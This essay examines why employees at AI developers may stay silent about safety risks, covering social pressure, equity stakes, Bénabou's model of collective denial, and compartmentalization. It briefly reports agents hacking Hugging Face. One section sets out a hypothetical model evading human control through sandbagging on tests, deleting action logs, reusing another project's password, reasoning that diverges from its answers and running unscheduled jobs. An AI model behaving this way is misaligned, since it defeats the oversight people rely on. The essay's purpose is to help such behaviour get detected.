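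Anthropic has long presented itself as the AI developer most concerned with safety. According to Fortune, the theory behind its effort to build very powerful AI first is that no rival would act as responsibly. An Anthropic employee who says AI could kill everyone is giving part of the reason for that strategy, while one who says the company is making the race worse, or that the dangers are exaggerated, is rejecting it. At a company where staff work mainly toward more capable models and popular products, an employee would stand out for fearing AI.

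| Opinion | At a company that presents itself as safety-focused | At a company focused on capability or products |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe | Easy to voice | Hard to voice |
| The dangers of AI are exaggerated | Hard to voice | Easy to voice |
| This company should not train its next model | Hard to voice | Hard to voice |

Fear of managers would produce much the same pattern as the spiral of silence, because managers tend to dislike the opinions that are rare among their staff. The two explanations lead to different predictions when most staff hold an opinion that managers reject. Staff would voice that opinion freely if the spiral were the only cause of silence.

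### Doubts about Anthropic from inside

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left in February 2026. In a resignation letter that he republished in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" in himself, in wider society and at Anthropic, where he said staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

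Sharma named no decision or incident, and he praised his colleagues' kindness and their willingness to make difficult decisions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* interpreted him as suggesting that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles, which goes further than his letter does.

The letter fits the prediction, since Sharma was blunt about the state of the world and vague about his employer. But confidentiality agreements gave him another reason to be vague. He said in a footnote that they prevented him from sharing two internal documents in which he had described the pressures in more detail. He had therefore told at least some people at the company what he thought.

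Yao Shunyu, a physicist who spent a year at Anthropic, left in September 2025 for Google DeepMind. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40% of his decision to the company's statements about China, which it had called an "adversarial nation". He believed most people at Anthropic would disagree with such a statement, but he still saw no way to stay. Most of his other reasons involved internal information he could not disclose. Yao did not say whether he had objected internally, but feeling alone in his view was evidently not why he left. He may have thought that agreement among colleagues would not change what executives said.

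Some staff do argue with those executives. *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati, 2026) quotes a person close to Amodei who said that employees can argue with him on Slack and that he replies "in good faith as a peer". AllMind's *Argue with Dario* reports that Anthropic's head of growth has also said the company encourages staff to challenge him there. Both people have reason to flatter the company, but Weinberg and colleagues give an example. The finance team complained when filters meant to catch requests about bioweapons cut into profit margins, and Amodei insisted on keeping the filters. Still, complaining about the cost of a filter is much easier than telling colleagues that their company should not exist.

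Evan Hubinger's support for Coxon is harder to reconcile with the prediction, because he was still working at Anthropic when he said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He did not say that Anthropic should therefore stop building more capable models.

Fortune notes that departing researchers have aimed most of their public criticism at OpenAI and largely spared Anthropic. Anthropic's staff may have less to criticize, or they may find it harder to criticize the company. OpenAI is also several years older, so more people have had time to leave it.

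### Where fear of AI should be unpopular

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, claims he lost his job for raising safety concerns. He says he repeatedly told his supervisors that the company was failing to prioritize safety while developing its chatbot, Grok. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), his lawsuit alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a planned safety presentation to its leaders. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports that he had warned about Grok spreading weapons-related information.

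If Kim's allegations are true, his colleagues had reason to fear punishment whether or not they agreed with him, and many may have agreed. In The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, one former employee says many people at xAI had become disillusioned with its lack of safety standards. Another says Musk viewed safety measures as censorship. Musk attributed some departures to a reorganization and replied that safety was everyone's job, according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026).

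Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow AI development, according to The Irish Times. An xAI employee who said that advanced AI might be dangerous would therefore hardly be contradicting him, but one who wanted to restrict what Grok could produce this month might be. Whether employees voice a general fear or object to a particular product may matter more than which kind of company they work for.

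Farewell messages don't help much in comparing companies. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI who led its research and safety work, announced his departure a day after Sharma's and thanked Musk. Ba may have been satisfied with xAI's approach to safety, or he may have been polite.

Hieu Pham publicly admitted to fear about AI while working as an engineer at OpenAI. He wrote on X that he could "finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing", according to The New Indian Express. He then asked what would be left for humans to do, so he may have meant a loss of purpose rather than extinction. Hundreds of his colleagues later signed the July letter.

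At most 18 people on that letter's first published list worked outside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so very few can have come from xAI. Anthropic had the most signers, which fits the prediction, but its chief executive had also signed.

The evidence about Meta is the thinnest. Some of its staff signed the July letter, and The Irish Times reports that AI researchers there also discussed Coxon's posts. Fortune (2026) reports that tech workers on Blind, an anonymous forum for verified employees, have said people are becoming less critical of their leaders, but they were describing the tech industry in general rather than Meta's attitude to the dangers of AI.

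### A popular opinion at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind now focuses more on improving and selling its Gemini models, according to Fortune (2026). In the dispute over military work, many of its staff openly voiced an opinion that management eventually rejected.

On February 26, 2026, Alexander Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, used an internal discussion channel to urge Google to stand with Anthropic against the Pentagon. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) recalls that his message received more than 125 heart reactions. He understood that Google discouraged organizing directly through large channels, so he privately contacted the people who had reacted. About 250 people signed the resulting petition to Jeff Dean within a day or two.

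The hearts showed everyone in the channel that many colleagues agreed, and clicking one was less risky than writing a message. Google signed the Pentagon deal anyway. Turner resigned, and he knew of only one other person who had left over it. He had considered whether several senior employees might threaten to quit together, but thought the company could break up such a group by offering a few of them large bonuses. In such a group, he wrote, "No one knows how on board the others really are". He was explaining his own strategy rather than describing a coalition that had failed, but staff may indeed know that their colleagues share an opinion without knowing what any of them would give up for it.

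Turner avoided quoting private conversations and asked readers to bear in mind that they could not check his descriptions of them. His account is therefore better evidence of open support among staff than of why senior people did not act.

### Staff who are less worried than their colleagues

Employees who think that safety worries are exaggerated have left few public accounts. Some of the best evidence comes from OpenAI before late 2020, when Amodei and his co-founders left to start Anthropic. Weinberg and colleagues report that Amodei was alarmed by where GPT-2, an early language model, might lead, while some of his coworkers considered it primitive. In 2019, the safety team delayed a $1 billion investment by Microsoft for several months because it worried that GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet trained, might match humans at most tasks. A former OpenAI leader told Weinberg and colleagues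 that the safety team "felt like a priesthood" and that such caution annoyed employees who were excited about selling products.

The team also kept many of its Slack channels and code repositories private, so other staff had fewer chances to see why it was worried or question its reasoning. But the former leader does not say that anyone hid their irritation at the time.

At Anthropic today, people who think the dangers are exaggerated might fear that colleagues will suspect them of joining for the money. Palazzolo's *The Cult of Anthropic* reports that some researchers call the company's devoted workforce "cultish". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Another person wrote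 on Blind that they had honestly said they would be unhappy, and that the interviewer had not seemed to like the answer. The question does not directly test opinions about risk, because a person can fear AI and still want their shares to be worth something.

Less worried staff also have less reason to speak. Someone who thinks a new model could kill thousands of people has a strong reason to risk embarrassment, while someone who thinks a safety test is unnecessary may decide that avoiding a week's delay is not worth an argument. Mild social pressure could therefore silence the less worried more completely, and their colleagues would then overestimate how worried the company is. But some do speak, as Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did when he commented that the current pace was not yet dangerous.

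### The case for sincere agreement

Companies may sound different simply because different people choose to work at them. Amodei and his co-founders at Anthropic recruited researchers who shared their views. Jan Leike moved there in 2024 after criticizing OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). Nicholas Carlini, who had objected to lawyers' edits at Google, joined Anthropic in 2025 to continue his research on attacks against AI models. He wrote in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that Google had been by far the best place for open research when he joined, but a lot had changed since.

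Moves like these can change a company's balance of opinion without anyone hiding what they think. If 50 of a company's 100 employees are worried and 30 of those 50 leave for a competitor, the worried share of its staff falls from 50% to 29%.

Working at an AI developer can also be consistent with fearing what it builds. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if they leave, but 19% if they stay and make the company more careful. They could sincerely warn that AI might kill everyone and still choose to work there.

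Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, describes some people in the industry as committed to their work but afraid of losing control of what they are making. She writes that their days are largely "good and full". In a passage reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026), she adds that many of the people she most admires at AI labs are deeply uneasy that they might be wrong. Hundreds of Anthropic's staff have also signed public statements of concern, so it is hard to argue that they dare not voice their fear of AI.

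Turner disputes that staying gives people much influence. He quotes DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who tried and failed to give it a separate legal structure from Google, then concluded that it was better to build trust with Google and be "at the table" when safety issues arose. Turner replies that Hassabis was at the table for the Pentagon deal, which contained no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He argues that equity, friendships and pride in the company make people in that position more likely to give way, though he accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Even if Turner is right, this would show that people overestimate their influence, not that they keep their opinions to themselves.

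A more serious problem is that employees may stop agreeing with their company's strategy, or may never have sincerely agreed with it. Weinberg and colleagues report that in early 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise not to release models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Someone who joined because of that promise might now disagree with the company's strategy.

Interviews can also select people who only claim to agree. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants would sincerely accept worthless stock for the sake of safety. The company hires all 50, plus 20 others who guess the preferred answer and give it. About 29% of the new staff have misrepresented their views, and each of those 20 may believe that everyone else was sincere. Fortune quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had done very well at ensuring "everyone has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason".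 Such faith would make it harder for the 20 in this example to discover one another.

### Telling agreement from silence

No survey has asked staff at all five companies the same questions. Employees' public statements are a poor substitute because they reflect what employers allow or encourage as well as what staff think. An Anthropic employee who posts about the risk of human extinction from AI is repeating a warning that the company's executives also give, while the same post might take more courage elsewhere. Five companies are also too few to separate the effects of culture from those of size, age and leadership.

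Pollsters could look for hidden opinions with a list experiment. They would randomly divide a company's staff into two groups and show one group four harmless statements. The other group would see the same four plus "The dangers of AI are exaggerated." Everyone would report only how many statements they agreed with, so most answers would not reveal what a person thought of the added statement. If the average was 2.0 in the first group and 2.3 in the second, about 30% of staff would agree with the added statement. If only 10% said so when asked directly, many would be hiding their view. If about 30% said so, there would be little sign of hiding.

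The method needs many respondents. Even with 500 people in each group and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the 30% estimate would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Pollsters could repeat the experiment using the statement "Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe." If the prediction is right, staff at Anthropic would be more likely to hide the view that the dangers are exaggerated, and staff at a product-focused company would be more likely to hide their fear.

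Comparing what people say before and after they change employers offers another test. Suppose a researcher moves from a product-focused company to Anthropic, and their private notes show the same fear of AI before and after the move. If the researcher discussed that fear with colleagues only after moving, that would suggest the workplace had affected what they said rather than what they believed. If they had spoken just as openly at both companies, the move would look more like a search for an employer whose views they shared.

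## Equity, pay and silence about risk

Employees who join a company because they share its views also gain a financial stake in it. Some may see a danger and keep quiet to protect their wealth. Others may find it harder to believe the danger is real because so much of their wealth depends on the company.

### What speaking up can cost

An employee might have $5 million in unvested equity, which they will earn only if they stay. If speaking up carries a 10% chance of losing it, the expected cost to them is $500,000. The benefit goes mostly to other people. For example, a warning might have a 1% chance of preventing an accident that would cost a million people $1,000 each. Its expected benefit to all of them together is $10 million, 20 times the employee's expected cost. But if the employee is one of the million, their own share is $10.

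The risk matters more to someone with few other savings. A person who values each doubling of wealth equally would pay about $1.2 million to avoid a 10% chance of losing the $5 million if they had $500,000 in other savings, but only about $550,000 if they had $20 million.

Employees risk less money by speaking up later, once more of their equity has vested. If the $5 million vests evenly over four years, only $3.75 million is still at risk after one year, and the expected cost falls to $375,000. An employee could therefore keep putting off a warning without ever deciding to stay silent, especially if new grants replace the equity that has vested.

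People who leave a company usually keep their vested equity, so OpenAI's threat to cancel it was unusual. But a public warning could make the equity less valuable, whereas a private one that led managers to fix the problem could protect its value. Equity should therefore discourage staff from going public more than from telling a manager. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* makes a similar point about fraud, which shareholders benefit from stopping before it gets out of control.

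### Bénabou's model of denial

In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou studied how a stake in a shared project can affect what people believe. He took the term from Janis but defined it more precisely. In his model, everyone receives the same bad news about the project, and each person either accepts it or explains it away.

Each member of the group then decides whether to carry on with the project, which takes effort, or stop. A person's eventual payoff is

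θ × [α × own choice + (1 − α) × average choice of colleagues]

where carrying on counts as 1 and stopping as 0. The project's value, θ, is high (θH) if the news is good and low (θL) if it is bad. The fraction α is how much a person's payoff depends on their own choice, and the remaining 1 − α is how much it depends on their colleagues. Before the payoff arrives, there is a period of waiting in which people enjoy hope or suffer dread in proportion to what they expect. This gives them a reason to ignore bad news, although they may then put effort into a project that they should have stopped.

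Suppose a project is worth +100 after good news and −100 after bad news, and the chance of good news was 80% beforehand. Each person's payoff depends 20% on their own choice and 80% on their colleagues' choices. The effort of carrying on subtracts 10, and hope or dread adds or subtracts a quarter of the payoff a person expects. The table shows how one employee fares after bad news.

| | Employee accepts the news and stops | Employee denies the news and carries on |
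|---|---|---|
| Colleagues accept it | 0 | −5 |
| Colleagues deny it | −100 | −95 |

If colleagues accept the news, an employee who denies it loses 10 through effort and 20 through their own mistake, but gains 25 from hope. The total is −5, so the employee is better off accepting the news too.

If colleagues deny the news and carry on, the employee loses 80 because of them. An employee who accepts the news also suffers 20 worth of dread while waiting for that loss, for a total of −100. One who denies it loses 100 in the end and puts in 10 worth of effort, but enjoys 15 worth of hope, for a total of −95. The hope is smaller than before because a person who habitually ignores bad news cannot fully trust their own optimism. Denial is now slightly better, even though everyone would have been much better off if they had all stopped.

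Bénabou uses the term "Mutually Assured Delusion" for cases where other people's denial makes the truth worse, and so more tempting to ignore. This happens only when carrying on after bad news harms the group (θL below zero). If carrying on still helps the group, colleagues' optimism makes the news easier to accept.

For some levels of sensitivity to hope, collective realism and collective denial can both sustain themselves, provided that

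(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

where q is the probability of good news. The right side is the harm that colleagues do to each person by carrying on, which someone in denial doesn't have to think about. The left side is how much self-doubt reduces the appeal of denial. In the example, the left side is 40 and the right side is 80, so the condition holds. If only 30% of each person's payoff depended on colleagues, the right side would fall to 30 and the condition would fail.

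Bénabou concludes that denial is more likely when people have a larger stake in the group's success and when success would be worth more. He expects it especially in companies whose complex new technology is usually profitable but has a small chance of disaster, and whose staff hold investments they cannot easily sell. AI developers whose shares are not yet publicly traded fit this description quite well.

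He also expects employees to adopt the attitudes of leaders whose decisions greatly affect them. That might protect Anthropic's staff from denying that AI is dangerous, since Amodei often says it is. They could still be too ready to believe that their own company is handling the danger well.

Unlike in the spiral of silence, employees in the model can stay silent even when they judge their colleagues' opinions correctly, so publishing an honest staff poll would change little.

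### Evidence that stakes affect beliefs

Some experiments support the idea that financial stakes influence beliefs. Bénabou describes one by Mayraz (2011), who assigned people to be buyers or sellers at a future price. Mayraz paid them for accurate predictions of that price, but their predictions still varied with how much they stood to gain from a high or low price.

People who keep quiet about their company's troubles to protect their wealth should want to sell its shares. Enron's employees had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved out of it, although they could have at nearly any time before the company collapsed. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30% of its stock until the last day. Bénabou also cites a study by Cheng and co-authors, which found that managers who worked with mortgage securities were more likely than lawyers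 or analysts in other fields to buy a house at the peak of the housing bubble. These choices look more like misplaced confidence than a cover-up, though some employees may not have known about the problems.

None of these examples tests the part of the model in which denial spreads between colleagues. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied such distorted beliefs at the level of a whole company.

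### Options, benefits and rewards

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) studied stock options and whistleblowing at 663 US companies that faced lawsuits over financial misreporting between 1996 and 2011. Stock options let employees buy shares at a fixed price, so they become more valuable as the share price rises. Among these companies, those that granted more options to ordinary staff were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. Fortune (2017) reports that the companies issued 14% more options during periods of alleged misreporting. From the start of the misreporting until its discovery, they granted ordinary staff options worth an average of 2.49% of the company's shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies.

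Call and colleagues took this as evidence that managers use options to discourage whistleblowing. But they did not assign options to companies at random, and nobody can count the employees who noticed the fraud and said nothing. In *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, the accounting professor Richard Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and argued that further research needed to rule out other explanations. For instance, companies with inflated share prices may find options a cheap way to pay people.

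Options may also encourage staff to take part in misconduct. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that companies managed their reported earnings more when ordinary employees received more of their pay in options. They did this by changing business activities, such as the timing of spending, rather than through accounting choices. The link was weaker at companies that were monitored more closely. Neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained the link.

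*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that employees made more workplace safety complaints to the government after US states raised unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less costly. Because the increases were unrelated to any one company's conduct, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the options study. It also concerns safety rather than accounting. Unemployment benefits would hardly matter to someone with $5 million in equity, but the result suggests that people consider what they could lose before they complain.

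Rewards can also encourage employees to speak up. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees revealed 41% of the cases in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Healthcare employees who report fraud against the government can often claim part of the money it recovers, but healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

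Posner's *Are stock options a counterweight to whistleblower bounties?* compares the two incentives. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. A 30% share of a $10 million penalty would be $3 million, so an employee with a one-in-six chance of receiving it would have an expected award of $500,000, enough to offset the cost in the earlier example. But the SEC rewards reports of broken securities laws, so an employee who reports a lawful model release as reckless would receive no award.

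### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company priced them at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under employee options and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, promises of shares that vest over time. At $83 each, the options and units total $232.5 billion, an average of $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees.

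That average is a poor guide to what a typical employee has. Early staff received many more shares than recent hires, some of the options may belong to former staff, and the total ignores taxes and the price of exercising the options. Anthropic has not disclosed how the equity is distributed, so outsiders rely on models. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026), a Reuters report, cites an estimate by Hill, a marketplace for private shares, that 598 employees other than the founders would hold at least $100 million each. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, citing another newspaper's account of Hill's estimates, puts the number at about 50. Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026) also cites Hill and reports that nearly every employee became a millionaire.

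Khaleej Times reports that holders of Anthropic options had $119 billion in paper gains on September 30, of which about $73 billion had vested. A dismissed employee would therefore often lose much less than their total holding. Recent hires have more to lose because most of their equity is unvested. According to a second Financial Express article, a quarter of the chief financial officer's 2024 options vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. On such a schedule, someone who left after 11 months would have no vested options.

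Dario Amodei's restricted stock units would also vest only if the listing went ahead. If ordinary employees had the same terms, they had a particular reason to avoid alarming the public in the months before the listing.

The listing also makes the financial effect of public criticism easier to see. Before it, the share price changed only when Anthropic raised money or arranged a sale. If an employee's warning now lowered the price by 1%, the average holding, valued at the offer price, would lose about $440,000. Colleagues would see the loss the same day and might blame the person who spoke. But share prices move for many reasons. *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and had fallen below $83 by the following Tuesday, amid wider market losses.

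### When staff can sell

Employees who turn shares into cash have less to lose if they later speak up about risk. Before the listing, Anthropic staff could sell only when the company arranged it. In a 2025 buyback, current and former staff with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that in April 2026 current and former employees and other shareholders sold about 180 million shares for $4.66 billion, or $25.91 each. Seven months later, those shares would have fetched more than three times as much, so employees who sold in April to become more independent gave up a lot of money, and their colleagues may have learned to keep their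 shares.

*Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) explains that employees could sell 10% of their holdings on the first trading day and can sell up to another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 annual results. If the price stayed the same, someone with $10 million in vested shares could sell $1 million on the first day and up to another $3.5 million after the results. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes further releases that continue past the company's second-quarter 2027 results. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the seven co-founders cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days.

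Most Anthropic employees will eventually have to sell shares through preset trading plans, in which they fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that many will have to wait at least 60 days between making a plan and selling, twice the SEC minimum. Requiring ordinary staff to use these plans is unusual. 董's *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例* cites a law firm's finding that only 13% of S&P 100 companies require or encourage even directors and executives to trade solely through them.

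Anthropic aims partly to let executives keep discussing sensitive information with staff without tempting anyone to trade on it. If this works, employees will know more about the company and have more chances to notice something worrying. But an employee who learns of a danger cannot quickly sell their shares, so they would have a financial reason to get the problem fixed quietly, and perhaps to delay any public warning until their planned sales had gone through.

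### OpenAI and other developers

OpenAI's staff still depend on the company to arrange share sales. These sales have been larger than Anthropic's, according to reporting by The Information cited in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX*. In 2023, a pending tender offer gave OpenAI's employees a financial reason to sign the letter demanding Altman's return. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that the company can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that dismissed staff could lose lucrative future payouts.

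OpenAI has also been preparing to go public. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported that OpenAI might file in the second half of 2026 and seek a valuation of up to $1 trillion. Tangermann wrote in late November 2026 that OpenAI was looking to go public after Anthropic. OpenAI's staff may now have the same reason to avoid alarming investors that Anthropic's staff had before November.

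Staff of Google DeepMind and Meta hold shares in companies that have been public for many years and earn most of their money from advertising. A safety scandal over one model would probably affect these employees' wealth less than that of employees at private AI companies, though they could still lose unvested shares if the company dismissed them.

### Wealth that makes speaking easier

Large share sales can also free people to speak. Someone with $20 million in the bank can retire after a dispute with their employer, while a new hire with a mortgage cannot. Equity could keep people quiet while they are earning it and make them more willing to speak once they have sold it. If so, concerns would come disproportionately from former employees and long-serving staff, who may no longer know about the newest models.

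Some people speak out even when they stand to lose a lot of money. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers although most of his family's wealth was at stake, and Coxon left Anthropic before any of his equity there had vested. These cases show that money does not silence everyone, but they do not show how many colleagues stayed quiet for financial reasons. In Movchan Agency's survey, 40% of the AI workers who gave reasons for keeping quiet cited fear of losing equity.

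More than 500 Anthropic employees signed the July 2026 letter less than four months before the listing, and most probably held equity or expected to receive it. Large stakes evidently did not stop them from expressing general concern, at least in a letter their company supported. Hubinger and Marks are better counterexamples because they publicly backed Coxon's much more alarming statement in September, while the company was preparing to go public. How much equity either held is unknown.

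Pledging equity to charity reduces what an employee personally stands to lose by speaking, but it doesn't remove the incentive to keep quiet. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Financial Express reports that the company has reserved around 934 million shares to match employees' donations. If the employee in the earlier example had pledged 80% of their $5 million, they would keep only $1 million, and their expected personal loss from speaking would fall from $500,000 to $100,000. Charity would bear the other $400,000 of expected loss, plus any matching donation. If a charity could save a life for $5,000, $400,000 would save 80 lives. A conscientious employee might therefore stay silent for the sake of others, which is easier to justify than doing so to protect their own fortune.

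The rules of Anthropic's 2025 buyback offer a way to test whether owning shares affects what employees say and believe about risk. Employees with 25 months' service could sell a fifth of their shares and those with 23 months' service could not, but the two groups were probably similar in other ways. If fear of losing money had kept people quiet, those who could sell should have raised more concerns afterward than those who could not. If their stake had also made them less likely to believe in the danger, they should have reported more worry in an anonymous poll. Anthropic had only about 800 employees at the time, so few would have been close to the cutoff, and selling a fifth of one's shares may not be enough to change anyone's mind.

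## Security rules that keep staff from comparing concerns

AI developers protect secrets through compartmentalization, which means giving employees access only to the information they need for their own tasks. This can also stop colleagues from combining what they know about a danger. An employee with no money at stake and no fear of managers may still say nothing because they have seen too little of the danger to be worried.

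### Why developers restrict access

A developer's most valuable secret is usually a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't get them back. Research methods are easier to steal because an employee can simply remember them.

A secret is much more likely to leak when many people know it. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 95% among 3,000 people and 5% among 50.

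AI developers do face threats from insiders. In October 2026, US agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Such tools make broad access riskier because a spy can find sensitive documents without knowing where they are stored.

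Safety can also require tight controls. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI isolated its training systems more strictly and expanded monitoring, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. It now trains its most advanced models without internet access, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports. These measures confine AI agents rather than staff, but a company worried about its own agents has another reason to limit what each account can open.

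### What is known about each company

OpenAI's rules are the best documented. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that it was developing projects under a system called "tenting". City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that only staff formally "read in" to a project can see or discuss it, and that even senior people are walled off from one another. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only employees cleared for the project could talk about it in shared offices. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with.

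OpenAI tightened security faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output. Tenting makes more sense as protection against spies and departing staff. It would not have prevented the alleged copying, because outsiders can collect ChatGPT's answers without inside help.

OpenAI's limits on which staff could see a project also had large gaps. The Indian Express reports that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects, and that staff had complained about this to executives and the board for years. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems, which could be true even if many other projects were widely visible. In August 2026, the company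 moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, so its staff may soon see less of each other's projects.

Much less is public about the other developers. Anthropic designed its share-trading rules partly to keep internal discussion open. But Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that in October 2026 the company told employees not to share some categories of information, including model architectures (the models' internal designs), with the testing organization METR.

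### Five people with one warning sign each

Suppose five people at an AI developer work on the same new model in separate projects. Each notices one odd thing and can think of a harmless explanation for it.

| Employee | Warning sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | The model scores lower when a prompt mentions testing | Confusing wording |
| Monitoring engineer | Records of an agent's actions are missing | A full disk |
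| Security analyst | An agent used a password from another project | Someone shared it carelessly |
| Researcher | The model's written reasoning no longer matches its answers | A side effect of training |
| Operations manager | An unscheduled job ran overnight | A colleague forgot to book it |

Before seeing a sign, each employee thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is evading human control. Each sign would appear 60% of the time if the model were evading control and 15% of the time if it were not, so seeing one sign multiplies the odds by four. That raises the odds from 1:99 to 4:99, or about 4%. If one person saw all five signs, they would multiply the odds by four for each sign, which gives 1,024:99, or about 91%.

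If each employee would raise the alarm at a 20% probability of danger, nobody does, because each has seen only one sign. Three signs together would raise the probability to 39%, so three employees could pass the threshold in one conversation if they were allowed to describe their work.

An anonymous poll would not reveal the danger, because none of the five people would be worried. Colleagues outside the project might assume that those with access would object if something were wrong, but nobody with access has seen enough to object.

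The calculation assumes that the signs have no shared harmless cause. If a single faulty software update produced all five, they would be little more alarming than one. The number of people who looked and found nothing also matters. If 33 people ran similar checks on a harmless model, about five would see a warning sign by chance. A meeting of only those five could raise a false alarm, so whoever combines the signs needs to see the clean results too.

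### Accounts from OpenAI

A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, that "details about safety procedures were very siloed" even for people working there. The employee could never tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was responsible. Someone who doesn't know what was promised cannot notice that a promised test is missing. But this is one anonymous account, and the employee did not describe any danger that the company missed as a result.

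Reorganizations can also separate people. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety policy, left OpenAI in late 2024 after it dissolved its AGI Readiness team. In a farewell message, she told colleagues that she was unsettled by changes over the past year and the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture. Her message did not mention access rules. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* describes a 2026 reorganization in which OpenAI reportedly disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and gave separate teams responsibility for areas such as biology and hacking. Specialists may now work more closely with the engineers in their own area, but they have fewer chances to notice a pattern across areas.

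### How tracing leaks discourages ordinary talk

When a news article describes internal matters at OpenAI, the company's security team reportedly enters the article's text into a special version of ChatGPT that can search company documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The tool then lists the files or channels that contain the published information and the people who had access to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* attributes this to a single source quoted by The Information and says it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

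This kind of search starts with everyone who had the information, most of whom never spoke to a reporter. Suppose an employee with an odd test result asks ten colleagues on Slack whether they have seen anything similar. If each colleague has a 2% chance of later telling a journalist, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. Investigators would then find the employee's message early in their search, even though the employee may have broken no law or company rule. The employee could avoid this risk by not asking, or by asking only in person, which would leave no record of when the concern first arose.

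AIWI warns that companies can investigate and narrow down who an anonymous source is, so tracing also deters staff from going to the press. However, tracing could widen access to sensitive material inside the company, because a company that is confident of finding leakers can let more people see it.

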